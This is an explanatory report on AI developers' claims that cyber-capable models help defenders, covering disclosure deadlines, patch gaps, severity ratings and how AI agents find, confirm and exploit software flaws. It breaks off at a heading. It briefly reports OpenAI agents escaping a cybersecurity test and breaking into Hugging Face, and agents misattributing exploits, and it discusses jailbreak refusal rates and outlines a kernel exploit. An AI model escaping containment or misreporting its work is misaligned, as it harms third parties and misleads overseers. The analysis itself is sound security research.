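# Claims of Benefit to Defenders in AI Developers' Cyber Risk Conclusions

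## Software flaws, fixes and developers' risk documents

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test whether a new model can break into computer systems and publish the results with a judgement of the danger. Increasingly, they claim that the people who protect software and networks can also benefit from using the model. This claim matters because a company's view of who benefits can affect whether it releases a model, to whom, and with what restrictions. Whether the claim is true depends largely on ordinary security work that long predates these models, beginning with how people find and fix flaws in software.

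A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to do something unauthorised, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about it, so no patch exists.

### From discovery to attack

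wolfSSL is an open-source library, meaning code that anyone may read and build into a product. Its job is to encrypt connections and check who is at the other end. Billions of devices use it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In March 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw in the way the library checks certificates, the signed files with which a website proves its identity. An attacker could use the flaw to forge a certificate and run a fake bank site that visitors could not tell from the real one.

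A flaw found by a model is only a candidate until someone checks it. Anthropic sends many candidates to outside security firms, which, according to its disclosure dashboard, reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a report for the code's maintainers. Anthropic's own staff checked the wolfSSL finding. The public log entry for the flaw, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, shows that the company sent its report, with a suggested patch, on 26 March and that the maintainers acknowledged it the same day. Anthropic sent the report privately under coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker first and publishing only after a fix or a deadline.

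The maintainers released a corrected version, 5.9.1, on 8 April, 13 days after the report. In the release notes, they rated the flaw Critical, thanked Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and recommended that affected users update. Solar Designer (2026) passed the notes on to a security mailing list in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*. The maintainers listed the flaw as CVE-2026-5194, an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign the identifiers and publish the records. An identifier lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw, but it does not itself protect anyone.

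A fix protects users only once it is installed, and wolfSSL's maintainers have little control over when that happens. wolfSSL is built into other companies' products, so a router manufacturer, for example, has to add version 5.9.1 to its own software before the router's owner can install the fix. SecurityWeek calls the manufacturer's delay the upstream patch gap. The broader term, patch gap, covers the time between a fix becoming available and users installing it.

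Anthropic held back its technical report until 2 June, 55 days after the patch, but attackers did not have to wait for it. The release notes had named the missing check on 8 April, and anyone could compare the old code with the new. Google Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, had seen attackers do this with other patches and quickly work out the details, even when the vendor tried to withhold them.

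Attackers did exploit a Linux flaw from the same weeks. Researchers at the security company Theori, with help from an AI scanning tool, found a way for someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine to take full control of it. They reported the flaw on 23 March 2026, and the kernel's developers committed a patch on 1 April. The flaw received a CVE identifier on 22 April and was publicly disclosed on 29 April under the name "Copy Fail". Most Linux distributions released since 2017 had the flaw, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, and a working exploit was on the code-sharing site GitHub within 24 hours of disclosure. CyberInsider reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use a day after disclosure, and gave federal agencies until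 15 May to deal with it.

The fix was four weeks old when CISA confirmed the attacks. Accounts differ on how widely it was available by then. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* reports that some major distributions still had no updates, while CyberScoop reported that the major distributions had issued patches before the disclosure. Even if CyberScoop is right, administrators still had to install the patches.

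### Severity ratings

Most ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which turns a flaw's technical characteristics into a number up to 10. For version 3, NIST, the US standards institute, lists scores of 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

A CVSS score measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely it is to harm anyone. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) quotes guidance from the organisation behind CVSS that nobody should use the score alone to assess risk. Copy Fail, which attackers exploited quickly, scored 7.8, which is high but not critical. The wolfSSL flaw was critical, yet Snyk's *Improper Certificate Validation Affecting wolfssl package* (2026) lists a statistical estimate of only a 0.02% chance that attackers will exploit it.

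Raters also disagree about severity. Mythos Preview found another wolfSSL flaw involving ARIA, a Korean encryption method. Claude and an outside security firm both rated it high, but the maintainers rated it medium, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*. Their reason, which is hard to see from the code alone, was that few users could be exposed, because ARIA support needs a proprietary Korean library and a special build option. It therefore matters whose ratings a developer has counted when it announces a number of "high- or critical-severity" findings.

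### Disclosure deadlines

For years, software makers have usually had 90 days to fix a flaw before its details are published. Google's Project Zero adopted this deadline after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting software makers choose the publication date. Under that arrangement, many fixes took over six months and some never came. With a deadline, the maker knows that the details will be published whether or not it has fixed the flaw. By July 2025, the team had applied the 90-day deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and published 95 of them without a patch, so it counts 95.5% as fixed in time. If a patch arrived early enough, the team waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install it. The deadline was seven days for flaws that attackers were already using.

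Project Zero defended publishing flaws before they were fixed by arguing that turning one of its reports into a practical attack took skill and money, and that anyone with enough of both could have found a flaw of their own. This argument depends on exploits being expensive to build, and AI models have made them cheaper.

In November 2026, Google Project Zero changed its disclosure rules. It still waits 90 days before disclosing a flaw, but it dropped the extra 30 days. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now assumes, as an imperfect working model, that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch is out. It also thinks several parties are now more likely to find the same bug while the software's maker is still working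 on a fix. On this view, long secrecy mostly gives users a false sense of safety.

Anthropic announced a similar change three days later. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, makers will have 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027; earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline. Project Zero refuses to vary its deadline by severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, it argues that severity changes the harm to users but not the chance that attackers will find the flaw. OpenAI, by contrast, left its timelines open-ended by default in June 2025. According to OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that would take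 longer to resolve.

Software makers objected to a sudden cut to the deadline. They told Project Zero that it would expose unfixed bugs to attackers while they were still improving their repair work, and that they might have to fix the team's bugs before more severe ones reported by others. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Both sides agree that attackers have become faster, but they dispute whether a deadline can make maintainers faster too. It is far from obvious that it can do so for a volunteer project that already has a backlog of reports.

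### Why one discovery serves both sides

A useful vulnerability report must describe where the flaw is, what triggers it and what an intruder could do with it. A maintainer needs that information to write a patch, but it is also most of what an attacker needs to start on an exploit. A working exploit, such as the one Mythos Preview built for the wolfSSL flaw, can also help defenders because it is good evidence that a reported flaw is real. People in the field call such knowledge and tools dual-use.

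An attacker who discovers a flaw can keep it secret and needs only one valuable machine that still has it. Defenders benefit later and gradually, as users install the patch on each machine. Much therefore depends on who finds the flaw first. A defender was first with wolfSSL, but an attacker was first with libwebp, a widely used image library. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) recounts how the libwebp flaw (CVE-2023-4863) was used in an attack on Apple's iOS that required no click from the victim.

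Two parties sometimes find the same flaw at about the same time. In the notes for version 5.9.1, wolfSSL's maintainers credited the discovery of two flaws, CVE-2026-5295 and CVE-2026-5448, to researchers at the Korea Institute of Energy Technology. Anthropic's dashboard lists both among the findings of its own programme. The two groups most likely found them independently. Anthropic has said that this is becoming more common, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. This gives defenders a reason to hurry, because an attacker with a comparable model has a fair chance of finding whatever they find.

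### Risk frameworks and system cards

A risk framework is a set of rules that an AI developer writes and publishes for classifying dangerous capabilities and deciding how to respond to them. It centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or may not release the model. A system card is the developer's own report of a model's test results and risk conclusions, usually published when the model is released.

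In September 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to do so. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find zero-days in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI ran automated tests and had experts assess the model. In the expert assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

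The Critical rating imposed requirements during development as well as before release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had to guard against malicious users and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. It trained Astra to refuse more requests, strengthened its automated filters, and added monitoring that can stop a task midway. It delayed parts of the development and release while this work went on, then judged the safeguards sufficient and went ahead. The rating thus allowed release under certain conditions, and OpenAI itself decided when it had met them.

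The Critical threshold concerns only what a model can do in an attack. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI calls helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach" and plans to widen their access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

Much of the argument about defender benefit turns on a few models and programmes:

- **October 2025, CodeMender:** a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests security patches, with human review before anyone submits them.
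- **February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex:** an OpenAI coding model, the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical.
- **April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing:** an Anthropic model that the company withheld from general release, and the programme through which about 50 partners used it to look for flaws in important software.
- **September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak:** OpenAI's first Critical model, and the programme through which it widens access to its strongest capabilities, with Daybreak Blue for defensive security work.

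### What a claim of defender benefit has to establish

Finding software flaws is the first of five steps, and the one AI developers can most easily demonstrate. Much of the benefit from each step can be lost at the next.

1. **The model finds real flaws.** A false report protects nobody and uses up a maintainer's time. In the wolfSSL case the maintainers' own Critical rating settles the matter.

2. **Somebody fixes them.** This takes a maintainer with the time to read the report and release a patch that works. wolfSSL's needed 13 days; a project with one tired volunteer may need far longer.

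3. **Users install the fixes.** On its dashboard Anthropic cautions that its count of patched flaws does not guarantee that anyone has installed the patches widely. The 13 days for wolfSSL are thus a measure of the maintainers' speed, and leave open how many of the devices are safe.

4. **Attackers would otherwise have used them.** This is the hardest step to show, because it concerns something that did not happen. If nobody else would have found a flaw for another ten years, repairing it now prevents no attack in that time, and the patch can even create a danger by pointing attackers towards everyone who has not installed it. Copy Fail had been in Linux since 2017, and CISA confirmed attacks one day after its disclosure. Frequent rediscovery is the best reason to think that attackers would have found many of these flaws anyway.

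5. **The gain exceeds what attackers get.** Attackers may use the same model, if they get past its safeguards, or a rival model with weaker ones. A developer can show that its model led to thousands of installed repairs and still not have shown a net benefit, if the same abilities let attackers do more damage in the software that nobody has repaired yet.

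## What developers say about defenders when they report cyber capability

In March 2023, OpenAI published its findings on GPT-4's cyber capabilities in the *GPT-4 System Card* and did not claim that the model would benefit defenders. Outside experts hired by OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the code was short enough, but did poorly at building exploits. OpenAI judged it less effective than existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities. The system card includes one example in which the model lists five weaknesses in a program and suggests a remedy for each, but OpenAI presented this only as an illustration of a "dual-use capability".

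Three years later, the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes the promise to defenders. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this model reached its High level for cybersecurity but could not rule it out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It describes them as "designed to impede and disrupt threat actors" and says it is working to make the same capabilities "as easily available as possible for cyber defenders". These statements describe what OpenAI intends and do not claim that any defender is safer yet. OpenAI made a bolder claim the same day in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the launch post for its trusted-access programme, where it wrote that such models can "dramatically strengthen cyber defense" and that defenders would get the most capable ones first.

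Two months later, in the launch post for Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It warned of severe consequences but saw reason for optimism in the same skills, and called the project "an important step toward giving defenders a durable advantage". OpenAI was even more confident in its action plan from the same month, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), saying it was sure that AI can "shift the balance toward defense rather than offense".

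That summer OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman treated the incident as a preview of what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do, and urged organisations to use AI on their own defences before then. In its Astra post of 1 September, OpenAI called help for defenders "a central pillar" of its safety approach, then warned that the model's safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately intended. Only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work at the start, so most defenders could not yet get the help OpenAI described as central.

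OpenAI officially adopted Brockman's phrase on 21 October, when its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* announced that "we are in a defender's window". The accompanying blueprint for governments described "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". This wording is more cautious than Anthropic's "durable advantage", but it probably does not mark a retreat by OpenAI. In April, OpenAI had already called the capability lead of democratic societies temporary, and hoped they would build a lasting advantage before malicious actors caught up. The blueprint does add a danger that the April plan left out, which is harm that a model does on its own initiative, as at Hugging Face.

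The latest documents rely more on results. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists software flaws that European agencies found using OpenAI's models and that software makers then fixed. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI also cited flaws discovered in Firefox and Linux when it previewed GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work.

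### Ten documents compared

The table covers ten public statements by OpenAI, its co-founder and Anthropic, from March 2023 to late 2026. Each either reports what AI models can do in an attack or argues for giving defenders such models. The entry for GPT-6 Cyber is based on press accounts of the announcement.

| Document | Capability described | Claim about defenders | Support offered for the claim |
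|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 card, March 2023 | Explains some flaws; poor at building exploits | None | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex card, February 2026 | Passes all three tests tied to the High level | Safeguards impede attackers while defenders get easy access | A stated aim; the three tests measure attack |
| OpenAI, trusted-access post, February 2026 | Works alone for hours or days on complex tasks | Faster discovery and repair, with defenders first in line | $10 million in credits; no results |
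| Anthropic, Glasswing launch, April 2026 | Surpasses all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws | A step towards a "durable advantage" | Thousands of flaws found; three patched examples |
| OpenAI, action plan, April 2026 | Existing models already useful for many cyber tasks | AI can tip the balance towards defence | 15 million messages a month asking ChatGPT whether something is a scam |
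| Brockman, summer 2026 | Agents chained several weaknesses to break into another company | AI may favour defenders fundamentally | Repairs to his own website |
| OpenAI, Astra post, September 2026 | Builds working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Helping defenders is "a central pillar" | No measure of benefit; two newly found flaws on their way to the maintainers |
| OpenAI, blueprint, October 2026 | Models escaped a test and compromised Hugging Face | A brief "defender's window" | An argument that AI allows defence at a scale impossible before |
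| OpenAI, NATO post, late 2026 | Helps find flaws in software that EU institutions use and in routers | Defenders find and fix weaknesses faster | Ten fixed flaws; maintainers' verdicts on 88 reports |
| The Vanguard USA on GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Finds new flaws in Firefox; builds Linux exploits | OpenAI spends computing power on repairing open-source code | Flaws that their owners have patched |

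Nine of the ten entries in the table come from OpenAI or its co-founder and none from Google, so the table mostly shows how one company talks. Several of the documents were written to promote defensive work, so their praise for it is expected. Comparing OpenAI's reports on particular models is more informative. The GPT-4 card makes no claim of benefit to defenders, while the GPT-5.3-Codex card and the Astra post do. With no reports in between, these three are not enough to show when the change happened, let alone establish a trend across the industry.

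They don't explain it either, but two explanations fit. GPT-4 was bad at exploits, so OpenAI may have had little to offer defenders in 2023. A developer also needs a reassuring argument more once its test results are alarming.

The claims in the third column also fall into five kinds, and evidence for one kind may not support another.

### The same skill helps both sides

Anthropic says the capabilities that make models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws in important software". OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. The same request could come from a programmer preparing a patch or an intruder preparing an attack.

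It is hard to dispute that a model skilled at attack can also help defenders find flaws. But defenders also have to patch those flaws without breaking the program, and pick out an intruder among thousands of legitimate users on a network. A model could be excellent at developing exploits and mediocre at both of these tasks. To establish that skill at attack carries over to defence, a developer would have to test the same model on both and publish both sets of results.

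OpenAI based its rating of GPT-5.3-Codex only on tests of attack. The model solved competition puzzles that require breaking into a program, attacked web applications with known kinds of flaw (it succeeded 90% of the time, against 87% for its predecessor), and carried out multi-step operations in a simulated network. OpenAI notes that this network lacks the defences and monitoring that might stop a real intruder. The rating therefore reflects how well the model attacks when nobody is defending. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, is a similar result. These tests are sensible for a threshold that OpenAI defines by attack, but they don't measure the defensive half of the claim.

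### Defenders get a head start

Here defenders may have no more skill than attackers but benefit from having it sooner, so the claim depends heavily on timing. Brockman put freely downloadable models only a few months behind the best ones in cyber capability. That is little time for the people OpenAI most wants to reach. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* describes water, power and local government staff who protect complex, ageing systems on limited budgets, and calls the window "narrowing".

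A head start also requires that attackers cannot use the restricted model. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one prompt that works, but OpenAI also has other safeguards, including automated filters and a search for abuse after the fact.

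Spending is weak evidence that defenders' head start has done any good. OpenAI has pledged $1 billion towards it, according to Coker (2026), *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, but that figure measures subsidised access, and an organisation can have access without fixing anything. The number of attacks would also be inconclusive. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months, but even if they do, the head start may have prevented something worse.

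Much better evidence would come from comparing the number of successful break-ins, once attackers had caught up, at organisations that had early access and at similar ones that did not. The comparison would need care because Project Glasswing's launch partners include Apple, Google and Microsoft, which would probably fare better than most even without a new model.

### Rivals will soon have equal models

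In several of the 2026 statements, developers assume that cyber capability will spread. OpenAI wrote in February that many providers would soon offer capable models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download and run. Anthropic expected in April that it would "not be long" before the capability spread, and OpenAI's action plan describes worldwide availability as almost certain.

This claim is a reason to think that holding a model back protects people less than it seems to, but by itself it doesn't describe a benefit to anyone. It is fairly easy to test by running the same cyber tests on each rival model when it is released, including open-weight ones, and recording how many months it trails. Brockman estimates a "few months" but cites no test for it, and if he is right, the head start is also short.

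### So many flaws were fixed

The most concrete claim of benefit to defenders, and the easiest to check, is that a model found flaws that have since been patched. Anthropic opened Glasswing with three such examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the third, Mythos Preview combined several Linux flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

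The examples are strong evidence that the model finds flaws that people and older tools miss, but weaker evidence that finding them prevented harm. Attackers might also have kept missing a flaw that everyone had missed for 27 years.

Large totals are also hard to interpret when it is unclear what was counted. Press accounts of GPT-6 Cyber give the same figure for Linux, 948, but differ on what OpenAI counted. CyberScoop reported that the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch reported patches covering 948 *potential* issues. Counts of findings and patches can differ greatly. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that a repair project OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits had 1,995 findings in late October and 466 accepted patches.

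A claim of this form would be convincing if it included evidence that patches for each flaw were installed and that attackers knew of the flaw or soon would have. OpenAI's NATO post comes closest. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed. If those attacks came from real intruders rather than the team's own tests, the fixes closed vulnerabilities that were already being exploited. It is unclear how many router owners have installed the fixes. It is also hard to tell how much the models contributed, because researchers directed the search and tested the findings on real systems.

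The same post cites two EU security bodies' review of 27 software projects, in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 reports they assessed. This is good evidence that the reports were generally valid, but it covers only reports that a maintainer had assessed, and the review also included models other than OpenAI's.

### Defence wins in the long run

The most ambitious claim is that AI will leave defenders better off even after attackers have the same tools. Brockman is the most specific about how. He says OpenAI has begun training models to write exceptionally secure code, with the goal of eliminating some kinds of flaw from new software. He also expects models that are good at mathematics to make formal verification practical. Formal verification means proving that a program does what its specification requires, and people have found it too laborious for most software. If both efforts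 succeed, attackers will have fewer and fewer flaws to find, even if they can search as well as defenders.

The argument is coherent, but it is weak on everything other than new code. In Brockman's own example of the danger, the agents that broke into Hugging Face used unknown flaws but also account credentials that had leaked onto the internet. A proof about the code would not have stopped them from logging in with those credentials. OpenAI's action plan also lists old systems near or past the end of their support among the weaknesses attackers exploit, and better code in new software does not protect those systems until someone replaces them.

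Brockman's evidence is a story about his personal website. ChatGPT found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour, partly by moving the site to a different host. He concedes that many were probably not exploitable on their own. A simple site that its owner can freely rebuild is close to the easiest kind of system to fix, whereas a hospital cannot change its systems in an hour.

Good evidence for the long-run claim would take years to gather. It would have to show that new software contains fewer serious flaws than old software of the same size, that repeated searches of the old software with increasingly strong models find fewer and fewer flaws, and, most importantly, that losses from attacks fall while attackers have models as good as the defenders'. The baseline for those losses is itself uncertain. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion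 a year but says it is hard to estimate.

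## How AI agents find and confirm vulnerabilities

Security teams automated part of the search for flaws long before language models, mostly with static analysers and fuzzers. A static analyser scans source code without running it and flags anything that resembles a known kind of mistake. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on random or slightly altered input until it crashes. In a discussion reported by InfoQ (2026), the security researcher Thomas Ptacek complained that analysers produce many hypothetical bugs, which people must sort at great expense, and that fuzzers produce crashes without context, which can stay unresolved for months.

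An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a code viewer and a debugger. The model requests an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. The agent can therefore read some code, guess where a flaw might be, and run the program to check.

Google Project Zero published an early design for such an agent, Naptime, which Google later developed into Big Sleep. Glazunov and Brand (2024) gave it four tools: a code browser, a Python interpreter for calculating precise inputs, a debugger, and a reporter for announcing success or giving up. They tried it on CyberSecEval 2, a test from Meta in which models must break small programs. Meta had shown each model the code and accepted only a single answer, with no reasoning. On the tests of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, GPT-4 Turbo had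 scored 0.05 out of 1. With Naptime, the same model scored 0.71 on one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Twenty attempts without Naptime reached only 0.20, so extra attempts explain little of the gain.

A result credited to a model may therefore depend heavily on the software around it. Glazunov and Brand also acknowledged that their test programs always contained a bug, whereas much of real security research is finding the right place to look.

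### Choosing where to search

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has more than 40 million lines of code, and an intruder can reach only some of them. An agent therefore begins by mapping the code to find the parts that accept data from outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI searched the kernel with GPT-6 Cyber, then unreleased. A first group of agents picked out code that matters for security and that a user with few privileges can reach. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, they selected 5,034 targets totaling 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the kernel.

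Some systems also build a threat model, a description of who might attack the program, what they would want and where they could get in. Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning product, derives one from the code and the program's past vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. Anthropic also shares a scanning harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, with some customers. The harness includes a similar threat-model builder, which puts the most likely targets first. Codex Security, the OpenAI agent formerly called Aardvark, also builds threat models and traces the routes an attack could take. It can scan a codebase in depth or review only recent changes, according to Penligent's summary of OpenAI's description.

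Naptime's designers describe no such step. They intended the system mainly for variant analysis, the search for flaws that closely resemble one already found. The known flaw gives the agent a starting point.

A map of the code can go out of date. XBOW, a company that sells automated attack testing, found a serious flaw in Linux code written for IBM mainframes. Few people had examined this code because it could not run on an ordinary PC. Kernel developers later restructured it, which let any ordinary Linux machine run it. An agent that maps the code afresh each time can notice this kind of change, while a reviewer relying on an old judgement about what is reachable would miss it.

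### From a suspicion to a crash

The agent next needs a hypothesis about how the code could fail. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model about 12,000 lines of Linux file-sharing code and no tools. The model found a place where one thread could free an object in memory while another thread was still using it. Programmers call this a use-after-free, and an attacker may be able to exploit it by putting their own data in the freed memory. To spot the flaw, the model had to work out that two connections could be active at once.

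Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that o3 found a known flaw similar to the zero-day in only 8 of 100 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. Those models are old now, but the results show why developers run an agent many times on the same code. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model could pursue several ideas in one run, but they found this highly inefficient and recommended separate runs. Separate runs help only if developers can easily tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

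An agent usually confirms a suspected flaw by running the program. It writes an input that should trigger the flaw, watches what happens in the debugger and adjusts the input. Naptime also builds the target with AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes memory errors easier to reproduce and detect. An agent can also set up a fuzzer, which normally takes specialist knowledge. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model did this for zlib, a data-compression library.

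When Naptime's agent reports success, a separate program verifies that the crash happened. This protects against a model that only describes a bug convincingly, but it doesn't guarantee that the crash came from the intended flaw. Glazunov and Brand found that many of Meta's harder test programs would crash on almost any unusual character because of a check unrelated to the planted flaw. After they removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

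Newer systems check candidate vulnerabilities in different ways. Claude Security reads the surrounding code in a separate pass to judge whether each finding is exploitable. Microsoft's MDASH has more than 100 specialised agents. One group flags suspicious code, a second argues for and against each finding, and a final group tries to trigger the flaws, according to The Decoder. Microsoft uses smaller, cheaper models for much of the arguing, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Debate can weed out weak findings cheaply, but several models can make the same mistake, so trying to trigger the flaw provides better evidence.

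OpenAI tried to trigger every candidate vulnerability from its Linux search. Its agents produced 2,308 candidates within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them (74.7%) in isolated virtual machines, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). The other 584 may still be real. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only about 3% of the remaining findings came from incorrect analysis by the model. A real flaw can be hard to trigger if, for example, it depends on precise timing or unusual hardware.

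### Why proof often becomes a partial exploit

A crash shows that a program has a bug, but many bugs are useless to an attacker, so somebody has to test whether this one can be used to break security. The mainframe flaw XBOW found let a user write 16 bytes to the wrong place in memory. Human reviewers thought this looked too weak to matter, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. XBOW's system used it to gain root access, or complete control of the machine, and the flaw received a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. Without the exploit, maintainers might reasonably have given the repair low priority.

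Maintainers also want proof because they receive so many bad reports. Taesoo Kim, who leads the MDASH work, told a Microsoft publication that the system can generate an exploit so that a developer can reproduce the flaw and confirm it exists.

Turning the Linux flaw CVE-2026-53264 into an attack took much more work than triggering a crash. Lee Jia Jie of the security company STAR Labs used AI to help find this use-after-free and write a test that set off the kernel's memory-error detector. That test alone was good evidence for a maintainer. To take over a machine, Lee also had to lengthen the brief period in which the flaw could be triggered, again with help from AI, then fill the released memory with his own data and redirect the kernel into running his program as root. The finished exploit worked in all ten of his tests, taking between 9 and 111 seconds, but it had to be rebuilt for other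 kernel versions, as The Hacker News' *Researcher Says AI Helped Develop Linux Traffic-Control Race Into Root Exploit* (2026) explains. Lee said the AI still had "many blind spots", and without a record of his prompts it is unclear how much of the work it did.

An agent can produce a working exploit but attribute it to the wrong flaw. In an early OpenAI run on Linux, agents reported 200 successful takeovers, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different zero-day from the one the agent was meant to test. The machine was vulnerable in each case, but a maintainer relying on the agent's account would have looked in the wrong code. OpenAI then tightened the task rules and added an independent check that each exploit used the intended flaw.

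### Duplicates, ratings and reports

Agents that search the same code in parallel find many of the same flaws. OpenAI grouped its 1,169 working root exploits by underlying cause and counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. MDASH merges duplicates before it tries to trigger the flaws, which saves work, but it has to identify the duplicates from the code alone. Claude Security also groups findings by root cause.

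The flaws an AI agent finds are not always zero-days, because other people may already know about them. Only 588 of the 948 flaws OpenAI found were previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. Of the rest, the kernel's developers had already patched 61 by the end of the ten days of scanning and analysis, and 299 were under public discussion.

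The agent then proposes a severity. Claude Security ranks findings by their impact and by what an attacker would need beforehand. All 948 Linux flaws, for example, require an account on the machine, so an outsider could not break in over the internet using any one of them alone. The last step is to report the flaw to the maintainer, often with a proposed patch. OpenAI has security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

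### What an attacker would also need

| Step | What a defender gets from it | Does an attacker need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the code | The parts that outsiders can reach | Yes |
| Building a threat model | An order for the search | Yes, though one promising route is enough |
| Forming a hypothesis | A suspected flaw and a way to test it | Yes |
| Running the program | Evidence for or against the suspicion | Yes, on the attacker's own copy |
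| Triggering the flaw | Proof that it is real | Yes, and usually a reliable exploit too |
| Removing duplicates | Fewer reports for maintainers to read | Hardly at all |
| Rating severity | An order for the repairs | Partly, to pick the most useful flaw |
| Writing the report | Something a maintainer can act on | No |

The most difficult technical steps are the same for attackers and defenders. The defender's remaining work is largely administrative, although it takes up much of the maintainers' time. The attacker still has to make the exploit reliable on other people's machines, deliver it and avoid detection.

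Outside testing suggests that models have recently improved most at the steps attackers and defenders share. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cyber abilities, judged that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, though not against fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 52% at evasion, which mainly helps attackers, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The small gain at evasion is mildly encouraging for defenders, but an attacker who already knows how to avoid detection can still use the model for everything else.

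### Three searches of Firefox

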